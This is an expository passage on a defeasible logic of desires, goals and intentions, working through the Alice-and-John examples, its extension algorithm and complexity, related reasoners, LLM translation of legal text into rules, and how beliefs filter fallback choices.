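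Logicians call the treatment of desires credulous because it accepts both sides of an unresolved conflict, whereas a sceptical treatment accepts neither. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, describe defeasible logic as a sceptical formalism that uses priorities between rules to prevent conflicts. The 2016 logic keeps this sceptical approach for every mode except desire.

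According to Governatori and colleagues, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer defended credulous goals in 2009, arguing that an agent can have conflicting goals only under a credulous interpretation, and an earlier paper by Prakken supports them. Governatori and colleagues reply that this interpretation does not suit an agent that has to work out its primary goals in a given situation, and they allow conflicts among desires instead. Both sides let an agent want incompatible things, so their disagreement is partly about the word "goal".

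A drawback of the sceptical treatment is that while Alice is undecided about John, she does not intend to visit her parents or watch a film either. She has no reason to reject these outcomes, but they come after John on her list, and she does not believe that visiting him is impossible. A credulous treatment would give her two opposed goals, and she would still need some way to choose between them.

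### One list, four results

An abstract example from Governatori and colleagues shows how the tests separate the attitudes. The facts are a1, a2, ¬b1 and O¬b2, and there are two outcome rules:

a1 ⇒U b1 ⊙ b2 ⊙ b3 ⊙ b4

a2 ⇒U b4

The facts a1 and a2 only activate the rules. The agent knows that b1 is false, and a norm forbids b2.

All four outcomes are desires because both rules are active and no rule opposes any of them. This holds even though b1 is known to be false and b2 is banned. The goals are b1 and b4, the first items on the two lists.

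For intentions, the fact ¬b1 excludes b1, so the next candidate in the longer list is b2. The ban on b2 does not affect intentions, so b2 becomes one. The longer list yields no further intentions, because the agent does not believe that b2 is false. The shorter list yields b4 as an intention as well.

For social intentions, b1 fails for the same reason as before and b2 fails because of the ban, so the longer list contributes b3. The shorter list again contributes b4.

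| Outcome | Desire | Goal | Intention | Social intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| b2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| b3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| b4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The outcome b4 comes last on the longer list, yet it is the only outcome toward which the agent holds all four attitudes. Without the shorter list, b4 would be only a desire. An outcome needs support from only one list, so a low position on another does not count against it.

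The row for b3 conflicts with the paper's informal definition of a social intention as an intention that violates no norm. By the formal definitions, b3 is a social intention but not an intention, because the search for intentions had already stopped at b2. The two modes are better understood as alternative plans. An agent that ignores norms pursues b2 and b4, while one that respects them pursues b3 and b4.

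### Alice's Saturday as a theory

We can derive Alice's attitudes in the same way. Her theory contains the Saturday rule, the belief rule about John being away, and the obligation rule about his confinement. The facts always include that it is Saturday.

Suppose first that John is away. The belief rule applies, so Alice believes that she will not visit him. Visiting him is still a desire, as are her other two options, and it is also her goal because it is first on the list. The belief rule supports "¬visit John" only as a belief. It could oppose the goal only through conversion, which would require Alice to have John's absence as a goal.

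The belief does defeat the intention to visit John, because beliefs prevail over intentions. Alice can reach the next item, visiting her parents, only because she has refuted this intention and believes she will not visit John. No rule opposes visiting her parents, so she intends to visit them. She does not reach the film, because she has no belief that she will not visit her parents. Her social intention is the same as her intention.

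Now suppose John is at home in the third week of his confinement, when the law bars visitors. The belief rule does not apply, because he is not away. The obligation rule gives Alice a duty not to visit him, but this duty does not affect her desires, goal or intention. It does defeat the social intention to visit him, and it lets the search for a social intention move to the next item, which is visiting her parents.

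| Attitude | John at home, no ban | John away | John at home, visits forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | John, parents, film | John, parents, film | John, parents, film |
| Goal | John | John | John |
| Intention | John | parents | John |
| Social intention | John | parents | parents |

In the last case, Alice intends to visit John and has the social intention to visit her parents. Governatori and colleagues let the agent or its designer decide whether to comply with the ban. Alice has to act on only one of the two intentions, since acting on both would mean visiting John, contrary to the ban, and then her parents.

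If we add the belief rule about chocolates, bringing John chocolates has the same status as visiting him in every row. When John is away, Alice still has the goal of bringing him chocolates but does not intend to. When the law forbids visits, she intends to bring them but has no social intention to do so.

### When John is both sick and away

Governatori and colleagues use another case to show how far intentions can differ from desires. John is in hospital, so he is both sick and away. Alice has not seen him for a long time and has recently visited her parents, so her Saturday rule is stronger than her rule about his sickness.

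Because the Saturday rule prevails, "¬visit John" is neither a desire nor a goal, but it still becomes an intention. The proof starts from the sickness rule, whose first item is "¬visit John". The stronger Saturday rule attacks that rule, but the belief rule about John being away counterattacks, because it supports "¬visit John" and beliefs prevail over intentions. Alice therefore intends not to visit John, and she also intends to visit her parents.

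Alice's intention not to visit John does not fit the paper's description of an intention as an acceptable outcome that does not conflict with the agent's beliefs, because her stronger rule had removed "¬visit John" from the outcomes she accepts. The paper defends such cases on the grounds that beliefs and norms sometimes lead a rational agent to commit to something it would reject on its preferences alone, and that here Alice is certain to succeed. But not visiting someone who is away takes no effort or planning, so it is not obvious what the intention adds to the belief.

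The result also depends on how the designer records the belief. Suppose we replace the rule about John being away with the fact "¬visit John". Alice believes the same thing and still intends to visit her parents, but "¬visit John" is no longer an intention, because step 3 of the proof requires a rule to answer the Saturday rule's attack, and a fact is not a rule.

### What the propositions establish

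Governatori and colleagues state several general properties that these attitudes have in consistent theories. A theory is consistent if its superiority relation has no cycles and its facts contain no contradictory pairs of certain kinds.

No theory both proves and refutes the same statement in the same mode. Nor does any theory prove both q and ¬q in the same mode, except as desires. For goals and intentions, the proof relies on the superiority relation having no cycles. If q and ¬q both held, every rule for q would be weaker than some applicable rule for ¬q, and vice versa. With finitely many rules, the superiority relation would then have to contain a cycle.

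This guarantee covers only an outcome and its direct opposite. Alice could still intend two visits that do not fit into one afternoon if no rule makes them mutually exclusive.

If an agent believes q, the theory refutes the intention and the social intention that ¬q. If the agent has a duty to bring about q, the theory refutes the social intention that ¬q. The paper also states that every goal is a desire.

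Not every desire is a goal, and not every goal is an intention. An intention or a social intention can be neither a desire nor a goal, as Alice's intention not to visit John shows.

The claim that every goal is a desire has a counterexample, however. Suppose Alice has an outcome rule in favour of cooking dinner on Saturdays and another that ranks visiting John first and not cooking second:

Saturday ⇒U cook

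Saturday ⇒U visit John ⊙ ¬cook

If the rule about visiting John is stronger, cooking is a goal but not a desire. Every item on a list is a candidate for a desire, so the stronger rule supports "¬cook" and removes the desire to cook. For goals, the rule stops at visiting John, before reaching "¬cook", so it does not oppose cooking.

The theory meets the paper's conditions for consistency. The short proof of the claim does not cover the case where a stronger rule opposes an outcome only further down its list. We could restore the claim by requiring a goal to be a desire as well. But not cooking is only Alice's fallback if she cannot see John, so it seems too strict to let it remove her desire to cook while she can.

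Facts create another gap because they may include attitudes, as the ban on b2 showed, and the logic accepts them without testing them. A designer could therefore list both Alice's intention to visit John and "¬visit John" as facts. The paper's definition of consistency allows this combination, so Alice would have an intention that contradicts her belief, which is the defect that Governatori and colleagues criticised in the BDI tradition. To avoid it, designers have to keep intentions out of the facts.

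### Can a fallback be a goal?

The paper informally describes a goal as the preferred desire on a list. When John is sick but at home, and the Saturday rule is stronger than the sickness rule, Alice has two goals according to the paper. She gets the goal of visiting John from the Saturday rule and the goal of a short visit from the sickness rule. This makes sense because the stronger rule overrules "¬visit John", which leaves the short visit as the best remaining item on the sickness rule's list.

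Under the formal definition, however, the short visit is not a goal. To reach it, Alice would have to prove "visit John" in a mode that prevails over goals, and there is no such mode. The definition is the same in the preprint and the journal article, so the mismatch is not just an error in an early draft.

The sentence that introduces the definition in the article describes another test, on which an item can be a goal only if no earlier item on the list is one. If this were the whole test, the short visit would be a goal, as intended. But when neither rule is stronger, neither first item would be a goal, so later items would become goals, namely a visit to Alice's parents and a short visit to John. This conflicts with the informal account, on which neither list yields a preferred outcome until Alice has decided between the two rules.

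A third test gives the intended answer in both cases. It lets a goal list move past an item only if the theory has refuted that item as a desire. A stronger rule refutes the desire it overrules, so the list can continue. When neither rule is stronger, both opposing outcomes remain desires, and the lists stop.

| Test for moving down a goal list | Goals if the Saturday rule is stronger | Goals if neither rule is stronger |
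|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | visit John | none |
| No earlier item is a goal | visit John, short visit | visit parents, short visit |
| Every earlier item is refuted as a desire | visit John, short visit | none |
| Informal account | visit John, short visit | none |

The paper's algorithm is based on two lemmas that treat goal lists much as the third test does. One deletes refuted desires from a goal list, and the other cuts the list off where the agent desires both an outcome and its opposite. Governatori and colleagues therefore probably intended something like the third test, although it would not remove the counterexample about cooking.

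The formal definition causes a related difficulty for intentions. When the Saturday rule is stronger and John is at home, Alice intends to visit him but does not intend to keep the visit short. The sickness rule moves past "¬visit John" only if she believes she will visit him, and intending to visit does not produce that belief. If we add the belief, she also intends to keep the visit short.

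## Computing the derived attitudes

We can apply the proof conditions to Alice's Saturday by hand, but a theory with thousands of rules needs an algorithm. Governatori and colleagues give one that computes a theory's extension, which is everything the theory proves or refutes in each mode. It repeatedly simplifies the whole theory until nothing new follows, rather than searching for a proof of one statement at a time.

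### Shortening rules and lists

The algorithm first replaces each outcome rule with four copies, one each for desires, goals, intentions and social intentions. The copies start with the same conditions and list, but the algorithm can then shorten each list separately. It also copies the belief rules that can convert to other modes.

A literal is a simple statement or its negation. When the algorithm proves a literal in some mode, it deletes the literal from the conditions of every rule that requires it in that mode, because those conditions are now met. When the algorithm refutes a literal, it discards the rules that require that literal. A rule with no conditions left is ready to apply.

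Two operations shorten the lists. Truncation cuts off everything after an item, and removal deletes the item itself. Applied at b, they have these effects:

truncation: a ⊙ b ⊙ c becomes a ⊙ b

removal: a ⊙ b ⊙ c becomes a ⊙ c

Suppose this is the copy of a rule for intentions. If the agent believes ¬b, then b cannot be an intention and the search may go past it, so the algorithm removes b. If the theory refutes the belief that ¬b, the search cannot go past b, so the algorithm truncates the list after b. Then b can still become an intention, but c cannot through this rule.

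After processing the facts, the algorithm works in passes. In each pass, it refutes every literal that no remaining rule supports in the relevant mode. It then takes each rule with no conditions left, finds the first unsettled item on its list and checks the rules for its opposite. If the item passes this check, the algorithm proves it and simplifies the theory again. It stops after a pass that settles nothing.

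### Tracing one rule through the passes

The abstract example in which one list gave four different results shows these steps at work. The facts are a1, a2, ¬b1 and O¬b2, and the rules are:

a1 ⇒U b1 ⊙ b2 ⊙ b3 ⊙ b4

a2 ⇒U b4

Copying produces eight rules. The facts a1 and a2 satisfy all their conditions, so every copy is ready to apply. The belief ¬b1 refutes b1 as an intention and as a social intention, so the algorithm removes b1 from the intention and social-intention copies of the longer rule. The duty O¬b2 refutes b2 as a social intention, so the algorithm also removes b2 from the social-intention copy.

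In the first pass, the algorithm finds no rule that supports ¬b2 as a belief. It refutes that belief and truncates the intention copy at b2. It also finds no support for ¬b3 as a belief or a duty, so it truncates the social-intention copy at b3.

| Copy of the longer rule | After the facts | After the unsupported literals | Proved from this copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | b1 ⊙ b2 ⊙ b3 ⊙ b4 | b1 ⊙ b2 ⊙ b3 ⊙ b4 | b1, b2, b3 |
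| Goal | b1 ⊙ b2 ⊙ b3 ⊙ b4 | b1 ⊙ b2 ⊙ b3 ⊙ b4 | b1 |
| Intention | b2 ⊙ b3 ⊙ b4 | b2 | b2 |
| Social intention | b3 ⊙ b4 | b3 | b3 |

The goal copy still has four items when it applies, but proving b1 truncates it there. The desire copy keeps all its items. The algorithm proves b1, b2 and b3 as desires in three successive passes, marking each as settled before moving to the next. The shorter rule already proved b4 in all four modes during the first pass. A fourth pass settles nothing, so the algorithm stops.

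It also stops when it reaches a loop, such as the rule that makes seeing a film acceptable to Alice only if she already desires to see one. That condition never disappears, but the rule still supports the desire, so the extension leaves the desire undecided.

### What the correctness proof covers

Governatori and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates on a finite theory, because every pass except the last settles at least one of finitely many literals. They also state that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning it returns exactly the conclusions the proof conditions allow. To support this, they argue in a series of lemmas, each covering one kind of simplification, that these simplifications leave the extension unchanged.

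One of these lemmas is too general because it allows the algorithm to remove any refuted goal, intention or social intention from the lists of the same mode. Suppose John is at home but Alice is tired, and a stronger outcome rule opposes visiting him. The theory refutes her intention to visit John, but she does not believe that she won't visit him, so by definition her list stops at that visit. Removing the visit from the list would wrongly make visiting her parents an intention. The removal is safe only if the algorithm has already truncated the list at the visit to John.

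No such ordering helps for goals. When the Saturday rule is stronger, a short visit to a sick John is a goal under the lemma but not under the printed definition. The correctness proof therefore needs a different definition of a goal.

### Why the running time is linear

The size of a theory is the number of literal occurrences plus the number of rules. The theory in the trace has four literals in its facts, five in the longer rule and two in the shorter one, so with the two rules its size is 13. Copying raises the size to 40, but each rule has at most a fixed number of copies, so the size grows by at most a constant factor.

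Governatori and colleagues state that the running time is linear in this size, so doubling the theory should at most roughly double the time. Each change to a rule deletes an occurrence of a literal, and the algorithm can delete each occurrence only once, so there cannot be more deletions than occurrences. This keeps the number of changes from growing with the square of the size, even though the algorithm may have to process every literal and processing one may mean changing every rule. The algorithm also does not have to search for the rules that contain a literal, because it finds them through hash tables, which look up an entry in roughly constant time.

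This argument is based on the number of deletions, but the printed procedure also scans all remaining rules in every pass. If a thousand belief rules form a chain, each supplying the condition of the next, and the algorithm visits them in reverse order, each pass applies only one rule. A programmer can avoid the repeated scans by keeping a queue of rules that have just lost their last condition.

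The measure of size also leaves out the superiority relation. If a hundred rules support visiting John and a hundred oppose it, the designer may have to state up to 10,000 priorities, none of which counts toward the size.

Even so, the method needs little computation compared with the logics of ordered disjunction, where finding the preferred models is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula of ordinary logic can be true. This is because the 2016 algorithm settles one literal at a time and never compares whole combinations of outcomes. It does not determine whether the resulting intentions are consistent with one another.

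A larger problem is that the logic has no variables. To say that visitors bring their hosts chocolates, a designer has to replace the general rule with one instance for every pair of people, a step called grounding. In a group of a hundred people, a rule with two variables has 10,000 instances, and a rule with three has a million. The running time is linear in the size of the grounded theory, which can be far larger than what the designer wrote. *A grounder for SPINdle defeasible logic reasoner* (Rohaninezhad, Arif and Noah, 2015) presents a separate program for grounding.

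### Reasoners and encodings

SPINdle, the reasoner that this grounder serves, is an open-source Java program from 2009. Lam and Governatori report in *The making of SPINdle* that it handles both standard and modal defeasible logic, and theories of more than a million rules. SPINdle predates the 2016 logic, for which Governatori and colleagues describe data structures but report no timings. Later rewrites in other languages include Racket's *Spindle*, based on the original, and *Spindle-Rust*, based on a Racket version that added trust-weighted reasoning.

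Houdini, a newer Java reasoner, began with propositional defeasible logic. *Houdini (unchained)*, by Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, presented that version as the first step towards one that handles obligations. *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*, by Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues, describes the later version, which covers defeasible deontic logic and so handles both obligations and permissions. This version works forward from the facts to the full extension. Pasetto and colleagues also want to extract proofs that can serve as explanations. This is harder with an algorithm that works by deletion, because the simplified theory no longer shows which rules led to a conclusion.

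Another approach is to translate the rules into a logic program and run an existing solver on it. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* uses a program that describes how defeasible rules support and defeat one another. Loops complicate the translation because defeasible logic leaves a statement supported only by itself undecided, like Alice's desire to see a film, while the well-founded semantics, a standard interpretation of logic programs, makes it false.

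Work with answer set programming has concentrated on law. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) encodes which rules oppose and defeat one another, and describes a plan to compile L4, a language for writing legal rules, into this form. Other encodings implement related logics of duty. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* represents obligations as constraints on the whole program. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses constraints that a solver may violate for a penalty, and the solver looks for the answer sets with the lowest total penalty. This is closer to ranking complete results than to activating the next item on a list.

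### Translating text into rules

These programs can't help until someone has written the rules. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) report anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of law a day. They tested whether language models could do the work, using 22 short passages about complaints, taken from Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. They gave eight models detailed instructions and three worked examples.

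One passage says that a supplier may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after following certain other clauses. A correct translation needs a general duty not to close complaints and a separate permission for each exception:

complaint ⇒O ¬close complaint

complaint, consent ⇒P close complaint

Here P marks a permission. Some drafts included the permissions but omitted the duty.

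Horner and colleagues checked, in order, whether each rule had valid syntax, the correct meaning, the right type of duty or permission, appropriate conditions and sensible names. Once a rule failed one check, it also failed all later ones. They averaged the rules' scores for each passage and halved the result if the rules left out part of the text. For example, if a passage has one perfect rule and one that first fails on its conditions, the rules score 1 and 3/5, which average 0.8. If the rules also leave out part of the text, the passage scores 0.4.

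They also compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. In the table, precision is the share of generated rules that fully match an expert rule, and recall is the share of expert rules that the model reproduced.

| Method | Rules generated | Conclusion matches | Whole rule matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 44 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 42 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
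| GPT-4o, all passages together | 36 | 30 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o after further training on 44 other passages | 45 | 41 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for the terms, GPT-4o for the rules | 44 | 36 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

The best of these methods failed to reproduce 16 of the 52 expert rules. The models always distinguished correctly between duties, permissions and prohibitions, but they made more mistakes with conditions. On *ANNOTARES* (2026), a dataset of German statutes, most models also identified legal consequences more accurately than the conditions for them.

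Some of the mismatches are not errors. One clause requires suppliers to explain their priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timeframe or ask for urgent treatment. The experts formalised only the first case, so models that included both lost precision. Experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

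The match rates understate how much other faults affect a reasoner. The models often gave the same condition different names in different passages, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". They also invented conditions for compliance with other clauses without writing any rule that could establish them. The 2016 algorithm would refute such a condition as unsupported and discard the rule that needs it, without indicating that the translation was at fault.

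The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may translate more accurately. In each of five runs reported in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model turned a policy sentence into a rule that passed six hidden test cases, though in two runs it first had to correct a syntax error. These rules were not in defeasible deontic logic, and translating a single sentence avoids the problem of keeping names consistent across sentences. The same work compared ways of finding faults in larger sets of rules. Ordinary static checks, which analyse rules without running them, found every planted structural fault. In sets of 64 rules, language models reviewing the rules found an unreachable rule in only two or three cases out of ten.

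A structural check cannot show whether a rule has the same meaning as the law. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) proposes having a model show its interpretation before it writes any code. The model first identifies who may do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. It then fills in the situation, explains how the text corresponds to the logic, and writes the rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues have people write the rules and then test them on example scenarios.

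Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because it seldom mattered in their passages, and they allowed only one conclusion per rule. Their results therefore don't measure how well models can write priorities or fallback lists. There is also often no text to translate for an agent's preferences, so someone has to ask Alice whether she would rather see her parents or watch a film when John is away.

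## Filtering by beliefs: which obstacles justify moving to a fallback

Even if someone has asked Alice for her ranking and recorded it correctly, she still needs a test for when to give up on visiting John and go to her parents instead. In the 2016 logic, she moves on when she believes that she will not visit him. This keeps her from setting out for an empty house, but it treats very different obstacles alike. John may be abroad, he may just be unlikely to be home, or Alice may know from experience that she will never make the effort to go.

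### Wishful thinking

Wishful thinking is believing something because you want it to be true. Alice would be doing this if she concluded that John must be at home because she would love to see him. Thomason (2000), in *Desires and Defaults*, set out to represent beliefs and desires with the same kind of rule and found that he had to add a protection against wishful thinking.

His rules are defaults, which work much like defeasible rules. For example, a father has asked his daughter to turn off the porch light, which gives him a reason to believe that it is off. But it was on when he last saw it, which gives him a reason to believe that it is still on. Because his daughter is reliable, he concludes that it is off. Thomason argues that desires go through a similar selection. People start with wishes, such as taking a long vacation and saving more money this year, and only some survive as wants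 that they act on.

A belief and a desire can support conflicting conclusions. Suppose a hiker thinks it is going to rain, believes that he will get wet if it does, and would prefer not to. If the two defaults about getting wet had equal standing, he could just as well conclude that he will stay dry. Thomason therefore gives beliefs priority. A desire default does not apply if the belief defaults whose conditions already hold, taken together, contradict its conclusion. Once the hiker has concluded that it will rain, the belief default about getting wet blocks his desire to stay dry, and the only acceptable set of conclusions is that it will rain and he will get wet.

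In the 2016 logic, the hiker also comes to believe that he will get wet, because outcome rules cannot produce beliefs. But staying dry remains a desire and even a goal, and the belief removes only the intention. In Thomason's logic, the wish does not appear in the conclusions.

Giving beliefs priority does not stop every kind of wishful thinking. Suppose someone would like decaf coffee and knows that she can have it only if the café has some, but has no idea whether it does. Nothing she believes contradicts the wish, so the default applies and she concludes that she will have decaf. It follows that the café has decaf, which she had no reason to believe.

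Thomason's remedy is to add planning. The agent first works out how it would like things to be, given its beliefs, and then chooses a sequence of actions. It keeps the result only if everything in it, including the outcomes it wants, follows from its beliefs and those actions alone. Ordering decaf passes this test if the customer believes that the café has it. Otherwise, none of her actions guarantees a cup, and the plan fails.

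The filter of Governatori and colleagues is weaker than Thomason's. An outcome passes if the agent has no belief against it, whereas Thomason's planner needs an action that would bring it about. Their customer never comes to believe that the café has decaf, but she intends to have it because nothing rules it out. If she has a belief rule that having decaf means the café has some, that rule converts, so she also intends that the café have some, even though she can do nothing about it.

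Thomason found a gap even in the stronger test, using an example of toy blocks on a table. The same problem can arise for Alice, who can succeed in visiting John only if he is at home. Any plan that includes a successful visit therefore implies that he is at home now. If she wishes he were at home, visiting him looks like a way to bring that about. Thomason could have banned such true statements from the agent's beliefs, but he thought that would be arbitrary. He suspected that a real solution needs an explicit account of causes, because a successful visit is evidence that John is at home but doesn't cause him to be there.

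### How closely goals must fit beliefs

Logicians in the BDI tradition prevent wishful thinking by restricting which possible worlds an agent can prefer. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) represent an agent's beliefs as one set of worlds and its preferences as another. According to *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), every preferred world must be one the agent believes possible, so a preference in this sense is a desire the agent believes is feasible.

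An odd consequence is that the agent prefers whatever it believes, because anything true in every world it believes possible is also true in every preferred world. If Alice is convinced that it is raining, she must "prefer" that it is raining, although she may prefer that it stop later. "Prefer" here has to mean something like "take as given when choosing".

Rao and Georgeff avoid this consequence. They require every branching world, or tree, that the agent believes possible to contain a goal tree, which is the same tree with some branches removed. Alice can therefore aim only at what she believes she could reach by choosing the right branch. But there may also be goal trees that are not part of any tree she believes possible. If something she believes inevitable is false in one of these extra trees, it is not one of her goals. Rao and Georgeff impose the same relation between goals and intentions,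 so an agent can intend only what is already a goal.

| Account | If the agent believes something is inevitable | If the agent believes something is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | it must prefer it | it cannot prefer it |
| Rao and Georgeff | it need not have it as a goal | it cannot have it as a goal |
| Governatori and colleagues | it need not intend it | it may have it as a goal but cannot derive an intention to achieve it |

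### The patient who does not want pain

The left-hand problem in this table becomes serious when the inevitable thing is unpleasant. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt. In many logics, it follows that she also intends the pain, which is the side-effect problem. *Pro-attitudes* explains that this problem arises naturally in logics of possible worlds. If an agent's goals are whatever holds in all the worlds where its goals come true, then every consequence that holds in all those worlds is also a goal.

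A patient who expects pain at the dentist but doesn't intend it should be delighted if the dentist offers a painless method. If she intended the pain, she would have a reason to refuse the offer or to look for another way of getting hurt.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent who intends one thing and believes that it implies another is not committed to intending the second. However, this protection is weaker than it sounds. Under Meyer and colleagues' simplified definition, an agent intends an outcome if it prefers that the outcome come about at some point, believes that the outcome has not yet come about, keeps this goal until it believes the outcome is achieved or out of reach, and believes that it will bring the outcome about by some action of its own.

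Now suppose the patient believes that fillings always hurt. All her preferred worlds are worlds she believes possible, so the filling hurts in each of them, and she prefers that she will be in pain at some point. If she is not in pain yet, she meets the second condition. If she keeps believing that fillings hurt until hers does, she also meets the third. If she believes that having the filling will cause the pain, she meets the fourth and intends to be in pain. She avoids this intention only if one of the conditions fails, for example because she is already in pain or comes to believe before the appointment that the filling won't hurt.

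In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the patient need not have pain as a goal, even if she never stops believing that fillings hurt. One of her goal trees can contain a painless filling, so pain does not hold in all of them. Her goals then partly describe worlds she considers impossible. She still intends whatever follows from her intentions by logic alone, because those consequences are true in every tree. If she intends to have a tooth filled, she also intends that she either has a tooth filled or robs a bank.

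Governatori and colleagues accept that the patient intends some pain as a means to an end. *Contrastive intentions* suggests why people disagree about such cases. It can seem wrong to say that someone intends a side effect, yet acceptable to say that she intends it rather than some alternative. On this view, an intention always relates an agent to an action and an alternative. The patient may intend a sore jaw rather than a lost tooth, without intending a sore jaw rather than a comfortable one. This view suits an agent that chooses from a ranked list, since it already chooses by comparing options.

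### Effective preferences

The linguists Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer reached a similar filter by analyzing the meaning of "want". The advice "If you want to see your parents, take the two o'clock bus" is good for someone who is going to act on that wish. Alice may also want to see her parents on a Saturday when she is going to John's instead, but then the bus is no use to her. Condoravdi and Lauer take "want" in such sentences to refer to what they call an agent's effective preferences, which are the ones it is committed to act on.

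Unlike ordinary desires, effective preferences must be realistic, so they cannot include an outcome that the agent's information rules out. They must also be consistent with one another. Two preferred outcomes can be incompatible, but the agent must then rank one strictly above the other so that it knows which to give up.

Alice's list of John, her parents and the film meets the second condition, because she can do only one of the three and has ranked them all. When she learns that John is away, the list is no longer realistic. Removing him leaves her parents above the film, and this shorter list satisfies both conditions. Her intention is now the top item, visiting her parents. The film remains an effective preference, which she can fall back on if her parents are away too.

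The correspondence holds for a single list, but the two approaches differ when there are several. If Alice would like to see both her dentist and her colleague on Monday but has time for only one, she must rank the two appointments under effective preferences. In the 2016 logic, two intentions conflict only if some rule makes one exclude the other, so she might intend both. Effective preferences are also stricter about goals. If she knows John is away, visiting him remains her goal in the 2016 logic but can no longer be an effective preference.

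Both filters ask only whether the agent's information rules an outcome out. Neither asks how likely the outcome is.

### Probably out is not the same as out

Suppose visiting John is worth 10 to Alice if he is at home and nothing if he is not, and visiting her parents is worth 7 for certain. She has time to try only one visit, and there is a 0.2 chance that John is at home.

She does not believe that John is away, because he might be at home. If she moves down her list only when she believes an option is impossible, she will therefore visit John. With a 0.2 chance that he is at home, the expected value of visiting him is 0.2 × 10 = 2, whereas visiting her parents would have been worth 7. Visiting John has the higher expected value only if the chance that he is at home is above 0.7.

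"Disproof" is slightly too strong a word here, because beliefs in the 2016 logic come from defeasible rules. A designer could write the rule that John is usually away at weekends, and on most weekends Alice would then believe that he is away and go to her parents. But the designer has to decide whether to make an 80% regularity a rule or leave it out, and nothing in the logic guides that choice. Conflicting evidence doesn't send Alice to the fallback. Suppose John's sister says that he is away, a neighbour says that he is in, and Alice trusts them equally. She then has no belief either way, so she sets out for John's house, just as she would if his sister had said nothing.

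In *The Little Nell Problem*, Thomason (2016) argues against an earlier proposal that the mere possibility of a bad result could be a planner's reason to act. A stock might go up and might go down, so under this proposal the planner would have a reason to buy it and an equal reason to sell. Alice likewise has little reason to pursue an outcome merely because it is not ruled out.

#### Thresholds

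If an agent moves to its fallback whenever an obstacle is likely enough, a fixed threshold can make it choose the worse option. Suppose Alice treats John as away whenever the chance that he is in falls below 0.25. If the chance is 0.2, she correctly goes to her parents. If it is 0.5, she still goes to John, for an expected value of 5, although visiting her parents is worth 7. And if she has quarrelled with her parents, so that seeing them is worth only 1, a 0.2 chance of finding John is worth taking, but she goes to her parents because the chance is below her threshold.

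No single threshold can be right in all these cases. Alice should switch when the chance of getting her first choice falls below the fallback's value divided by the first choice's value. This ratio is 0.7 in the original example and 0.1 after the quarrel. It can't be calculated from a fallback list, which records only which outcomes are better. To set the threshold, Alice would have to specify how much better they are, and she could then compute expected values directly.

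Thresholds also work badly with long lists. Suppose Alice knows that exactly one of her twenty friends is at home but has no idea which, so each is 95% likely to be out. If she believes whatever is at least 90% likely, she believes each friend is out, although she knows that one is in. This is a version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. If her list ranks the twenty visits above a film, she skips every visit and chooses the film. That may be sensible if she has time to knock on only one door, but it is plainly wrong if her friends all live in the same building.

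#### Degrees of belief

Another reply is to give up all-or-nothing belief. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi represent beliefs, goals and changes in both with possibility theory, which grades how possible things are. They keep Rao and Georgeff's requirement that goals must not contradict beliefs, while letting the agent believe something without having a goal about it. They argue that their account avoids the side-effect problem.

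Grades let an agent distinguish a slight doubt about John from a strong one, but they do not by themselves solve Alice's problem. In possibility theory, the grade of "A or B" is the higher of the two grades, so grades do not add up as chances do. Alice can say that John is more plausibly out than in, but the comparison with her parents still requires a way to weigh plausibility against value.

Full probabilities and utilities would provide it, but they would also remove much of the reason for using lists, which is that people can usually say what they would do next more easily than they can put numbers on it. Thomason thinks the two methods can be used together. His hiker, soaked by the rain, can go home to change, adding two hours of walking, or hike on wet. The logic narrows his options to these two plans, and he then chooses by comparing their drawbacks directly. Thomason acknowledges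 that the logic ignores probability, which is acceptable only when the agent could bear the consequences of acting on a false assumption. He also acknowledges that adding risk would mean reworking how the logic treats belief.

#### When trying is cheap

The example was also unfair to the list in one respect, because it gave Alice only one attempt. John lives near her parents. Suppose she can knock on his door and walk on to her parents if nobody answers, and that the detour costs her half a point. Trying John first is now worth

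0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6.5 = 7.2

which is more than the 7 she gets by going straight to her parents. With these costs, she should try John first whenever the chance that he is in exceeds one in seven. The unanswered knock then gives her the belief that her list was waiting for, and she moves on.

Thomason recommends much the same for an agent with conflicting beliefs. If a failed attempt does no harm and leaves the alternatives open, the agent may pick one belief arbitrarily, act on it, and keep the other plans as fallbacks. It should not pick the belief that makes its plan look best, because that would be wishful thinking again. To know whether this strategy is safe, the agent has to reason about what happens when an attempt fails. Thomason says standard planning formalisms leave out this kind of reasoning.

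Alice could do even better by telephoning. If she learns for certain whether John is in before she leaves, her expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6. Knocking on his door first is worth 7.2, so the call is worth making if the trouble of making it subtracts less than 0.4. If she moves down her list only when an option is ruled out, she has no reason to call, because nothing has ruled out her first choice.

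### Predicting one's own failure

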